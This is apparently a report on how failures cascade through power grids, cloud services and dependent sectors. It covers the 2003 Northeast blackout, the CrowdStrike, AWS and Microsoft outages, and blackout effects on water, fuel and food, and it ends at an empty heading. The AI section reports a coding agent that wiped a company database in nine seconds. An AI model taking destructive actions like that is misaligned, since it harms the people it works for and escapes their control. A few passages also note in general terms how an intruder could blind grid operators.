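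Operators had nearly two hours to act between the alarm failure and the loss of Sammis-Star at 16:05:57. The Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then, about 2.4 percent of the 61,800 MW eventually lost, could have prevented the wider blackout. But FirstEnergy had few breakers for cutting off customers remotely. Its operators also began to understand the emergency only about 20 minutes before it was too late, when working alarms would have given them an hour.

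Once the fast phase began, only automatic equipment could react quickly enough. If the relays had been set to trip overloaded lines more slowly, the grid might have stayed stable for another 15 minutes to an hour, perhaps long enough for someone to cut demand.

An intruder who froze a utility's alarms could leave its operators just as unaware, without damaging any equipment. That alone would not cause a blackout. In Ohio, three major lines also had to hit trees within 36 minutes, so an attacker would need either similar luck or a way to trip lines. A cheap defence, which FirstEnergy lacked, is a separate alarm that sounds when the main alarm system fails.

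### How often do very large blackouts happen?

The Task Force plotted North American outages from 1984 to 1997 by the number of customers affected. Widespread outages were rare, but they happened more often than a normal distribution (a bell curve) would predict, a pattern statisticians call heavy-tailed.

Cascades help to explain the pattern. In a simple model, each failure causes r further failures on average, where r is less than 1. One initial fault then leads to an average total of

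1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r) failures.

If each failure causes an average of r further failures, one initial fault leads to an average of two failures in total when r is 0.5, ten when r is 0.9, and a hundred when r is 0.99. The value of r may be low on a mild night, when lines have plenty of spare capacity, and close to 1 on a hot afternoon with several plants out of service. The same fallen tree can therefore cause many more failures on the hot afternoon.

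How often very large blackouts happen depends heavily on how blackout sizes are distributed. Suppose, as an invented example, that blackouts affecting at least a million people happen once a year, and that each tenfold increase in size makes them ten times rarer. Blackouts affecting at least 10 million people would then happen about once a decade, and those affecting at least 100 million about once a century. If sizes instead followed a bell curve with an average and standard deviation of one million people, a blackout affecting 10 million would practically never happen.

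In the heavy-tailed case, a forecaster with ten years of records would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no blackout that affected 100 million people, and might wrongly conclude that one was impossible. The forecaster would also underestimate the average harm, because blackouts affecting 10 to 100 million people would be a tenth as common as those affecting 1 to 10 million but would affect as many people in total over the long run.

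The real record can mislead in a similar way. The largest outage in the 1984–1997 data affected 7.5 million people in the western states in August 1996. The 2003 Northeast blackout hit an area with almost seven times as many people. It would have been less surprising to anyone who also counted the 1965 blackout, so it helps to use the longest record available.

Extending this curve to the blackout that GovAI considered, in which 100 million people lose power for a week, would be risky. The curve counts the customers who lost power but not how long they were without it. The size of a blackout also has a limit. The 2003 blackout affected only about 10 percent of the demand on the eastern grid, and it did not spread to the western or Texas grids, which have only a few direct-current links to the eastern one. On the other hand, an attacker, unlike an accident, can wait for a hot afternoon when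 the grid is already under strain.

### Cutting demand and splitting the grid

Operators can often keep power on for most customers by cutting off some, which is called load shedding. Automatic relays do this when frequency falls. In North America in 2003, they generally started at 59.3 Hz and cut off more customers in steps as frequency dropped. The last step was just above 57.5 Hz, the frequency at which generators disconnect to avoid damage. NERC, the North American reliability organisation, required enough of these relays to shed at least 25 to 30 percent of demand. An area with 1,000 MW of demand and 750 MW of supply could regain its balance if the relays acted quickly enough.

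Other relays shed load when voltage falls. These were optional, and Cleveland and Akron had none.

Islanding means running part of a grid separately, with its own generation. Engineers sometimes plan islands in advance, but islands can also form by themselves when lines trip during a cascade. An island stays powered if its supply roughly matches its demand.

Load shedding can stop a disturbance from growing into a widespread blackout. On 2 July 1996, the voltage collapse near Boise grew into a blackout that affected two million people. The next day, similar conditions returned and voltage began to collapse again, but an operator contained the disturbance by manually cutting off some customers. Texas operators also cut off customers to protect their grid during the winter storm of 2021.

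The results in 2003 were mixed. Automatic relays shed roughly 25,000 MW across the region, and some islands survived:

- **New England and eastern Canada's Maritime Provinces** had nearly enough generation for their own demand, and most customers there kept their power. Operators still had to cut off about 500 MW by hand in the next half hour to keep voltages stable.
- **Western New York** had large hydroelectric plants nearby. Its island kept supplying about 5,700 MW of demand and became the starting point for restoring power in New York and Ontario.
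- **Eastern New York**, including New York City, shed more than 7,000 MW, but most of it blacked out anyway.
- **Ontario** shed 7,800 MW in two steps. Frequency still fell to 56 Hz, and most of the province lost power.

The Task Force found that many generators had tripped too early because nobody had coordinated their settings with those of the load-shedding relays. As a result, the islands were losing supply while they shed demand. Power was also surging back and forth so violently that even an island with supply and demand well matched would have had trouble stabilizing.

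Planned islands have also failed. Engineers had designed the western grid to split into two islands in an emergency, but in December 1982 the control signals arrived late and it split into four. More than five million people lost power. The Task Force concluded that a similar scheme could not have protected parts of the Northeast in 2003, because there was no clear enough signal in time and the split itself could have set off damaging surges.

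Load shedding therefore works best early, while the grid is still stable, and islands do best where there is plenty of local generation. Both also depend on correct relay settings. An intruder who changed those settings might weaken a grid's last defence without causing a visible fault until the next emergency.

### Data centres that disconnect together

Grid operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a large power plant. Data centres have created the opposite problem, a sudden loss of demand.

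On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, which caused six dips in voltage within 82 seconds. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, but about 60 data centres dropped off the grid, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*. This removed about 1,500 MW of demand.

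The data centres had switched to their own backup power to protect their computers. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains that some data centres count voltage dips, typically switch to backup power after three in one minute, and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours. Frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz and the event did no serious harm, but operators had not expected it.

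A larger event, itself a small cascade, followed on 22 July 2026, when part of a Virginia line pulled loose, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. Data centres drawing almost 3,000 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which made another 1,100 MW of data centres disconnect, according to PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States.

PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4 percent. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz and that operators brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. The data centres returned within half an hour. By comparison, frequency in western New York's island reached 63.4 Hz in 2003, high enough to trip several nuclear reactors. Frequency in the Virginia events stayed far below that level, but the amount of demand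 that disconnected more than doubled in two years.

NERC had already warned the industry on 4 May 2026 with a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind and only the third in its 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). In the alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), NERC asks grid companies to take seven actions. These include finding out how each data centre's protective equipment behaves, working out which faults could disconnect many sites at once, and setting up direct communication with the data centres' operators.

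Companies had to reply by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for ignoring the advice. Federal regulators have since ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by 31 December 2026. PJM does not expect rules until 2027 on how large a disturbance data centres must tolerate without disconnecting. Those rules matter most for preventing a repeat, because demand can disappear within seconds, leaving operators almost no time to respond.

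The problem also affects plans to contain a dangerous AI by shutting down data centres. The two main clusters in northern Virginia can together draw up to about 6,400 MW, so disconnecting them all at once could cause a much bigger disturbance than the one in July 2026. Unless there was no time, a government would do better to warn grid operators first and disconnect the data centres in stages, so that power plants could reduce their output at the same pace.

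## How does one software fault take down services worldwide?

A software fault can spread worldwide because a company can send the same change to machines in every country within minutes. A program in Sydney may also stop because it can't look up something it needs in Virginia. A blackout, by contrast, spreads only through electrically connected equipment, which is why the 2003 blackout never reached Texas.

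A single fault can spread because many systems run the same software, or because many services rely on a few shared ones. Overload can then keep a system down long after engineers have fixed the original fault.

### The same software everywhere

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program that watches computers for signs of a break-in. On Windows, part of the program runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers a small file that described new suspicious behaviour. The file made the program try to read a 21st input value when it had only 20, which crashed Windows.

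CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The effects were disproportionately large because many of those machines belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that already had it. They restarted, loaded the file and crashed again, often before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start many of them by hand in a stripped-down mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they often had to type a long recovery key first. At 15 minutes per machine, repairing all 8.5 million by hand would take about 2.1 million hours, or one 40-hour week for about 53,000 technicians. Unlike NotPetya, the file had not destroyed any data, so a machine worked normally once the file was deleted. Most machines were running again within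 about a week.

### Hidden reliance on shared services

Programs find each other through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical address of a computer. Services often depend on DNS through several layers of other services. ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, gives the example of HDFS, a file storage system that depends on a coordination service called ZooKeeper, which depends on DNS.

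In October 2025, a DNS fault disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. It began in northern Virginia, in the group of data centres that AWS calls US-EAST-1, and affected a database service called DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the company's own automation deleted the database's address:

1. One program regularly writes a new plan, which lists the addresses that DNS should give out for DynamoDB. Three copies of a second program put the plans into effect. AWS runs three so that the work continues if one fails.
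2. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
3. Meanwhile, another copy put a much newer plan into effect and started deleting old ones.
4. The slow copy finally applied its plan. Its check was out of date by then, so it replaced the new plan with an old one.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. DNS had no address left for DynamoDB in that region, and the automation could not repair the record.

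Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The defect was already in the software, but it caused a failure only when the timing was unlucky.

From 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October, programs could not make new connections to the database. Many other AWS services rely on it, so they failed too. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Companies that used Amazon's call-centre service could not take calls properly, and some callers heard only a busy tone.

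The outage also showed that some services elsewhere relied on Virginia. Some customers could not log in to manage their systems in other regions. Redshift, a service for analysing data, rejected certain logins in every AWS region because it looked up user groups in Virginia. AWS's customer support site switched to another region as designed, but then locked customers out because a system that supplied account details gave invalid answers, and AWS had planned only for that system not answering at all.

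### Overload that outlasts its cause

AWS engineers restored the DNS records by 02:25, after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption continued until 14:20, almost 12 hours later.

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. A network fault makes every request fail for a minute. The programs that sent them are set to retry three times, so each request becomes four attempts, and the service faces 700 × 4 = 2,800 attempts a second. When the fault ends, the service stays overloaded because attempts are still arriving faster than it can handle them.

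The service doesn't recover by itself because a long queue has built up. By the time the service answers a request, the program that sent it has given up waiting and sent another. The service is working at full capacity, handling 1,000 of the 2,800 requests, but nearly all its answers arrive too late to be useful, so the retries continue. If the answers arrived in time, there would be fewer failures and so fewer retries, and the load would fall to about 1,600, then about 1,100, and soon back to 700.

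Engineers can break the cycle by cutting traffic. Each new request can turn into four attempts, so a service that can handle 1,000 attempts a second should admit fewer than 250 new requests a second until the queue clears, then gradually let in the rest. Engineers could also turn off retries, which would bring the load back to the normal 700 requests a second. Adding servers would work too, but the service would need capacity for 2,800 requests a second, four times its normal traffic.

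Engineers call it a metastable failure when a system slows down after a shock, such as a burst of traffic or the loss of some machines, and stays slow when the shock is over. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) describes this persistence as the difference from ordinary overload. The term comes from *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Charapko and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed a decade of experience with very large systems and found that metastable failures had caused widespread outages lasting from minutes to hours. These failures can happen without any bug or broken hardware. The root cause is often a feature that engineers added to make the system more efficient or reliable. Retries, for example, help when one request in a thousand fails but do harm when all of them fail.

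Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, thought the paper was important but that it overstated how new the idea was, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew of similar problems. The pattern occurs at more than one company. For *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched public incident reports from organisations of all sizes and studied 22 metastable failures in depth.

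A service can be at risk for years without any visible sign. The example service works perfectly at 700 requests a second, but a one-minute fault can bring it down for hours. At 200 requests a second, the same fault would produce at most 800 attempts a second, and the service would recover on its own. Idle servers cost money, though, so owners have a reason to run closer to 700. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) shows how engineers can combine mathematical models with simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable. That helps with known weaknesses, but building systems that withstand unforeseen metastable failures was an open problem, according to Bronson and colleagues.

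Amazon's long recovery included a failure of this kind. AWS rents out virtual computers that run on its physical servers. A management system checks each physical server every few minutes and renews a "lease" on it. A server without a lease cannot take new customers. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases began to expire when the database became unreachable. When it came back, the management system had to renew so many leases that attempts timed out before finishing and had to be queued again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse".

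Engineers had no set procedure for it. They tried several remedies, and at 04:14 they limited incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 05:28. But by then the system that connects new virtual computers to the network had its own backlog, which took until 10:36 to clear.

Virtual computers already running before the outage stayed healthy throughout, so customers who did not need to start new ones or use the affected services could carry on. One missing address caused the Amazon outage, and CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* puts the potential losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars. That is far less than the $10 billion that van der Merwe suggested as a warning line for cyberattacks.

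### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes. The failure started in the network gateway, a set of servers between users and many Microsoft 365 services.

Microsoft had updated these servers in July to fix an earlier problem. The update contained a defect that made tasks on a server wait for the same locked resource, and the backlog used up the server's processor and memory. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft had run its load tests on weaker machines.

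The defect did no harm for more than three months. Then three routine events coincided:

- **Extra traffic:** about 15 hours before the outage, automatic systems moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and video service, to the gateway that email uses.
- **Reduced capacity:** nearly 14 percent of the gateway's servers were out of service. Microsoft first attributed this to an unrelated fault and later, in Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), to planned maintenance.
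- **Peak demand:** the working day in North America reached its busiest hours.

The gateway could have handled this combination if it had not had the defect. With 14 percent of the servers missing, each of the others had to carry about 16 percent more traffic (1 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.16). When a server stopped responding, automatic systems moved its traffic to others that still worked, and some of those failed as well. Overloaded power lines can trip one after another in the same way. Within two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding. If the rest had shared the normal traffic, each would have carried more than five times its usual load.

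Engineers were slow to see what was happening. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) describes 15 hours of scattered server failures before Microsoft realised it had a bigger problem. The timeline in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) shows that, after the main alert, engineers took about three more hours to work out that missing servers, rather than extra traffic, were causing the high load.

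Restarting servers helped only briefly, because waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back. Engineers eventually wrote an update that reverted the faulty code, and began installing it about 15 hours after the outage started. They brought servers back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The disruption ended at 16:10 UTC on 13 November, 23 hours and 50 minutes after it began (365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*).

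The defect was still on the servers and could stop them again, so this was not a purely metastable failure. But the waiting traffic made recovery harder in much the same way as in the worked example.

Microsoft said on 13 November that the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. In the same statement, Microsoft blamed a network capacity upgrade, but two days later it attributed the problem to the July defect instead.

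### Why the safeguards did not contain these faults

**Staged release** means installing a change on a few machines first and watching them before installing it on the rest. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but it sent files like the faulty one to all customers at once to respond quickly to new attacks. A trial on a few thousand machines would probably have revealed the problem within minutes. The company has since started releasing these files in stages too.

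Microsoft released its July update in stages over several weeks and saw no problems. Staged releases work well for catching faults that appear immediately, but this defect appeared only under unusual load. The update was also harder to undo because Microsoft's usual tools for quickly reversing recent changes were little use against one made several months earlier.

Isolated regions are meant to keep a fault in one place. In the Amazon outage, customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use them, but isolation failed for services in other regions that relied on logins in Virginia. Microsoft also had gaps between the groups of servers in different regions, but a separate problem, which its first report did not explain, stopped it from containing the cascade. Microsoft had a second gateway, built differently from the first. Microsoft Teams could move between the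 two, but Exchange Online handles too much traffic to switch.

A customer can isolate itself further from faults by using two cloud companies. AWS's Virginia region had suffered a similar outage four years earlier (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and Microsoft's cloud, Azure, failed for about eight hours the week after Amazon's in 2025. If two providers were each down for ten hours a year, at random and independently, both would be down together for an average of only about 40 seconds a year. But if both sets of computers run the same security program or use the same login service, their failures aren't independent, and one fault can stop both at once. Running everything twice also costs a lot, so many companies will accept a day's outage every few years.

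**Load limits** make a service turn away some requests so that it can answer the others in time. They do the same job as load shedding on a power grid. In the worked example, limiting retries to 10 percent of normal traffic would cap the load at 770 requests a second, and the service would recover as soon as the network did.

Automatic systems also need limits on how much working equipment they can remove. During the Amazon outage, a system that checks servers' health tested new servers before their network connections were ready. It removed some healthy servers, restored them when they passed the next check, and then removed them again. The extra checks overloaded the system, which led to the removal of more capacity. Engineers stopped this at 09:36 by turning off automatic removal. AWS now plans to cap how much capacity a single load balancer, a device that shares traffic among servers,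 can remove in this way. It also plans to slow incoming work when queues grow long, and to test its lease system's recovery as well as its normal operation.

Load limits are probably the most useful of these measures for surviving an unforeseen fault, because they work whatever caused the overload. But they turn away some customers to serve the rest.

### Outages involving AI

AI agents now write a lot of software, and companies are starting to let them install and run it. None of the three outages has been traced to an AI agent, and the documented cases of harm by agents are smaller. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Nobody could have intervened that quickly, so the company's protection had to come from limits on what the agent could delete or from backups it could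 not reach.

Mistakes in AI-written code seem to be common. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report in which four in five organisations said they had suffered outages because of such code. But the figure doesn't show how serious the outages were, or whether human programmers would have caused fewer.

AI may also have contributed indirectly to a run of American outages in November 2026, which affected banks, airlines and the National Security Agency's internal network. Bank executives and NSA officials reportedly told Congress that the outages were caused by rushed fixes for security flaws that AI had found (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) also describes IT teams rushing to install fixes, some of which caused failures. A congressional official said that organisations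 were installing more fixes at once than their systems could handle (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*). Despite that last headline, these accounts attribute the outages to how people responded to what AI found, rather than to AI itself. Rushed fixes also don't explain the Microsoft outage, since Microsoft had spent weeks installing its July update.

If the reports are right, a three-week staged release gives attackers that long to use a flaw, but skipping the stages risks an outage like CrowdStrike's. AI makes the choice harder for defenders by finding more flaws. An organisation could install fixes on its most exposed machines first and keep the slower schedule for the others, which would at least stop one bad fix from disabling everything.

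Predictions about AI agents that run systems go well beyond this evidence. Boris Tane, who has founded a company based on the idea, argues that agents should respond first when software fails and call a person only when they are stuck. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) responds that this amounts to putting automatic control under agents, which may be the most complex software people have ever built. He expects strange failures as a result. The Amazon and Microsoft outages make this forecast plausible, because in both, much simpler automation made things worse by working as designed.

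Agents could also make dormant defects harder to trace. After three months, a team that makes 100 changes a week has 1,300 possible causes to check, or 13,000 if agents let it make ten times as many changes. But agents can search those changes much faster than people can, and an agent might have noticed within minutes that Microsoft's gateway was short of servers. This helps only if the agents still work during the outage. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, was among the services that failed on 12 November, so a company that plans to use agents for repairs should run them on separate systems and keep staff who can do the work without them.

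## What stops working after power and networks fail, and how soon?

Most essential services can run for a limited time after a power cut on their own batteries, fuel or stock. A mobile phone mast may last a few hours and a hospital a few days, so during a long blackout more services fail over time, even if nothing else breaks.

### How long backups last

Phone and internet services fail in stages. A home router stops as soon as the power fails unless it has a battery. Mobile masts usually have batteries that last two to eight hours. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the American communications regulator tried to require eight hours of backup at masts and 24 hours at telephone exchanges, but the rule never took effect. During the Iberian blackout of April 2025, many people could make calls at first but lost their signal over the afternoon as the batteries ran down. Large exchanges and data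 centres also have diesel generators, typically with enough fuel for one to three days.

Water can keep flowing for a while because gravity pushes it down from towers and hilltop reservoirs, but tall buildings need pumps. In the 2003 blackout, drinking water pumps stopped in New York buildings with more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. Parts of Cleveland ran dry within hours because the city's main pumping stations had no backup power. Sewage pumps also stopped, and untreated sewage flowed into rivers and harbours.

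Filling stations store plenty of fuel underground, but most have no generator to power the pumps. Four days after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, a US government survey found that about two-thirds of the area's filling stations had no petrol for sale. Some had no electricity to pump their fuel, and others had power but were getting no deliveries.

American hospitals have to plan for 96 hours without outside help, but the plan can include evacuating, so many store less than 96 hours of fuel. Generators also fail, and during Hurricane Sandy, one large New York hospital moved more than 300 patients down dark staircases after flooding disabled its backup power.

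Card payments stop almost at once because they depend on the shop's terminal, the phone line and the bank's computers all working. Cash machines stop working too, so people can spend only the cash they already have. In March 2019, a blackout lasted for most of a week in much of Venezuela. Hyperinflation had made cash scarce and most people paid by card, so many could buy nothing unless they had US dollars.

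Food stays safe for about four hours in a closed refrigerator and about two days in a full freezer. Shops hold more food, but they depend on frequent deliveries and usually have only a few days' stock of the most popular goods.

Many of these backups need more diesel after a few days. A one-megawatt generator at full power burns about 270 litres an hour, or roughly 6,500 litres a day, so a region with 100 of them needs about 22 tanker loads a day. Deliveries depend on working fuel depots, telephones to take orders and some way to pay, so hospitals, exchanges and waterworks may all run short at about the same time.

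### A timeline

The table traces the effects of a blackout across a large region. "O" marks an effect that has occurred in a real event. "M" marks one predicted by a model or calculated from how long backup power typically lasts.

| | First hour | First day | Third day | Second week | Second month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Telecommunications** | Home internet stops (O) | Many mobile masts run out of battery (O) | Exchanges and data centres run short of diesel (M) | Service survives only where fuel arrives (M) | Many households still have no mobile signal (O) |
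| **Water and sewage** | Upper floors of tall buildings lose water (O) | Some cities lose pressure and spill sewage (O) | Storage tanks empty where pumps have no generator (M) | Treatment works run short of chemicals (M) | Many households still have no running water (O) |
| **Fuel** | Most filling stations cannot pump (O) | Queues form at stations with generators (O) | Most stations have nothing to sell (O) | Generators stop where deliveries fail (M) | Supply recovers only as fast as power does (M) |
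| **Hospitals** | Generators start, but a few fail (O) | Patients who use electrical equipment at home seek help (O) | Many generators near the end of their fuel (M) | Patients miss dialysis and medicines (O) | Delayed treatment keeps causing deaths (O) |
| **Payments** | Card terminals stop (O) | Cash machines are off and many shops close (O) | People run out of cash (O) | Banks need cash brought in from outside (O) | Wages and benefits arrive late or not at all (M) |
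| **Food** | Shop tills stop (O) | Refrigerated food spoils (M) | Freezers thaw and popular goods sell out (M) | People eat substantially less (M) | Everyone could still have enough, if shared equally (M) |

Most of the observed entries for later periods come from Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the grid in September 2017. Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 households for *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (2018). By the end of 2017, the average household had spent 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile coverage. The hurricane also knocked down masts and damaged pipes, so a blackout alone might do less harm. But a country that lost power everywhere would have no unaffected region to help it, whereas Puerto Rico could get help from the mainland, including planeloads of cash from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank.

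The modelled entries are much less certain, and the US government's advisers have acknowledged this. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a group of executives and officials who advised the president, concluded in *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage* (2018) that an outage lasting weeks or months would overwhelm existing plans and resources. One of its two main recommendations was to learn more about how failures spread between sectors and how that would affect repairs and people's survival. A utility usually knows how long its own batteries last, but it may not know whether its telephone company plans to use the same fuel supplier.

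### How Texas cut the power to its own fuel supply

In February 2021, a winter storm exposed one of these hidden connections, between the gas and electricity systems in Texas. The state gets much of its electricity from gas, which power plants mostly burn as it arrives by pipeline. Many of the pumps, processing plants and compressors that deliver the gas run on electricity, and neither system has much in reserve.

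The cold arrived on 8 February 2021 and froze equipment at gas wells and power plants. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (FERC and NERC, 2021), the official inquiry by the federal energy regulator and the grid reliability organisation, counted 1,045 generating units in Texas and neighbouring states that failed, failed to start or had to reduce their output, many of them more than once.

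Early on 15 February, as people heated their homes and power plants kept failing, the frequency of the Texas grid stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, protective relays would have started to disconnect more plants, and the whole grid could have collapsed. Operators prevented this by ordering utilities to cut off customers. The cuts eventually reached about 20,000 MW.

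Some of those customers were gas companies. Utilities tried to spare the sites they had listed as critical, but many gas companies had never applied to be listed. Some had even joined schemes that paid them to use less power during a shortage. If an operator cuts off a gas processing plant that uses 10 MW and supplies power plants generating 500 MW, the grid soon loses that 500 MW.

Gas production in Texas fell by nearly half. The inquiry found that fuel shortages were the second most common cause of power plant failures, after freezing equipment, and that cutting power to gas suppliers had helped shut down some wells, NBC DFW reported. Of the generating units affected, 57 percent ran on gas, according to Utility Dive (2021). For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable in Texas, nearly half the state's record winter demand.

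The loop between gas and electricity worsened the blackout but did not start it. Power loss accounted for only about a fifth of the fall in gas production, and some of that power loss came from lines the storm had brought down. Freezing weather accounted for about twice as much of the fall. If gas companies had kept their power, Texas would still have had a serious shortage, though probably a smaller and shorter one.

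Operators had also meant to rotate the cuts so that each neighbourhood would lose power only briefly. This was difficult because they had to leave some circuits on to serve critical customers, and others on so that they could be cut automatically if needed. As a result, some people had no power for up to four days in freezing weather.

Forecasters had predicted severe cold days before the storm. FERC and NERC note that it was the fourth time in ten years that cold had endangered the grid in this part of the country or beyond, although unplanned outages were more than four times as large as in 2011, the previous worst case. But many utilities had not worked out which of their own customers kept the power plants running.

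### Calculating how losses spread

Economists have a simple way to calculate what happens when two systems depend on each other. Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang adapted it from input-output economics, which tracks what each industry buys from the others. Their model uses the equation

q = Aq + c

Here q lists the "inoperability" of each sector, meaning the share of its normal output that it cannot deliver. A value of 0 means the sector works normally, and 1 means it has stopped. The list c contains the losses that the shock causes directly. The table A gives the share of each sector's loss that passes to every other sector.

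Suppose an attack directly removes 50 percent of a region's power. Telecommunications loses 0.6 of whatever share power loses, and power loses 0.2 of whatever share telecommunications loses, perhaps because operators can no longer control distant substations. The attack does not touch telecommunications directly. So

power loss = 0.5 + 0.2 × telecommunications loss

telecommunications loss = 0.6 × power loss

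The losses build up in rounds. Power loses 50 percent, which costs telecommunications 30 percent. That loss costs power another 6 percentage points, so power is now down 56 percent and telecommunications 33.6 percent. Each further round adds less. To find where this ends, substitute the second equation into the first:

power loss = 0.5 + 0.12 × power loss = 0.5 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 57 percent

Telecommunications then loses 0.6 × 57, or about 34 percent, of its service, even though no one attacks it. The feedback adds about 7 percentage points to the loss of power.

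In the model, if backup batteries halved the dependence of telecommunications on power, from 0.6 to 0.3, the loss in telecommunications would fall from 34 to 16 percent. The loss in power would also fall slightly, from 57 to 53 percent.

A later version of the model adds time, so sectors can recover at different speeds. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* describes how he and two colleagues applied it to six hypothetical attacks on the United States. They estimated that a failure at a large cloud provider would cost $0.5 billion to $1.3 billion, and an attack on several critical sectors at once $24 billion to $47 billion. The estimate for an attack on hospitals ranged from $6 billion to $62 billion, depending mainly on how badly they were affected and how quickly they recovered. Even the highest figure is about 0.3 percent of the country's annual output.

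Some of these estimates look too low. In one scenario, attackers cripple the main internet providers for about a week, at a cost of $1.5 billion. The American economy produces more than $500 billion a week, so that estimate implies that losing much of the internet would reduce that week's output by less than 0.3%.

One likely reason is that input-output tables measure dependence by money. A shop might spend 1 percent of its income on its internet connection, which makes the connection a minor input in the table, but without it the shop can't take card payments and may have to close. The basic model also has no thresholds. If a waterworks loses 10 percent of its pressure, customers on the ground floor may hardly notice, while those at the top of a tower get no water. With the strong dependence of 0.9 in both directions, the equations would give an impossible power loss of 263 percent, which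 means that both systems stop.

The simple equation's other big omission is stocks, such as battery power. In the worked example, telecommunications loses 34 percent at once. If every site had eight hours of battery, it would lose almost nothing in the first hour and perhaps far more than 34 percent on the second day. The equation therefore overstates the early damage and may understate the later damage, which is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to know how soon to act.

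### Food in a digitised society

System dynamics models keep a running total of stocks, such as fuel in depots or food in shops, and update it step by step as deliveries arrive and people consume. Herwix, Tieman and colleagues (2023), in *What Happens When the Machines Stop?*, used this method to simulate the food supply during two extreme, prolonged blackouts. They varied how far the society had digitised and found that a highly digitised one coped much worse, a danger they call "digital fragility".

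In the opinion article *Replacing humans with machines is leaving truckloads of food stranded and unusable*, Alzuhair (2026) argues that British food now moves only when databases and automated systems recognise and approve it. Good food can be stuck in a lorry because a computer has no record of it. Something similar happened in July 2021, when ransomware spread through a software supplier and disabled the tills at Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain. Coop closed hundreds of shops, although they had both food and electricity.

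In a less digitised society, workers know how to do these jobs on paper, have suppliers they can call, and can read prices off labels. Staff can improvise some of this in a crisis. Coop's customers could go to other supermarkets, but they would have had fewer choices if every chain had lost its tills at the same time. ITU's *When digital systems fail* (2026) considers failures on that scale from solar storms, cut submarine cables and other causes, and warns of a possible "digital pandemic".

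How long the failure lasts may matter more than how digitised the society is. Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, built a model that connects the grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce. They checked it against the Venezuelan blackouts of 2019, then simulated two disasters in the United States:

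- **A severe cyberattack on the grid**, with recovery in weeks or months. People would eat much less, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if the food were shared equally.
- **An electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion**, with recovery in a year. This could lead to famine.

Equal sharing would be hard to achieve, since people would have to organise it without most of their usual communications. Without it, families with money, cars and full cupboards would eat better than others, and some people could starve even if there was enough food for everyone. The Venezuelan check is useful, but that country was already in an economic crisis and many people there had lived through shortages. Four of the five researchers also worked on the digital fragility study, so the two papers are not independent evidence. No rich country has been without power for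 months, so nobody can yet check the American results.

### How many people die

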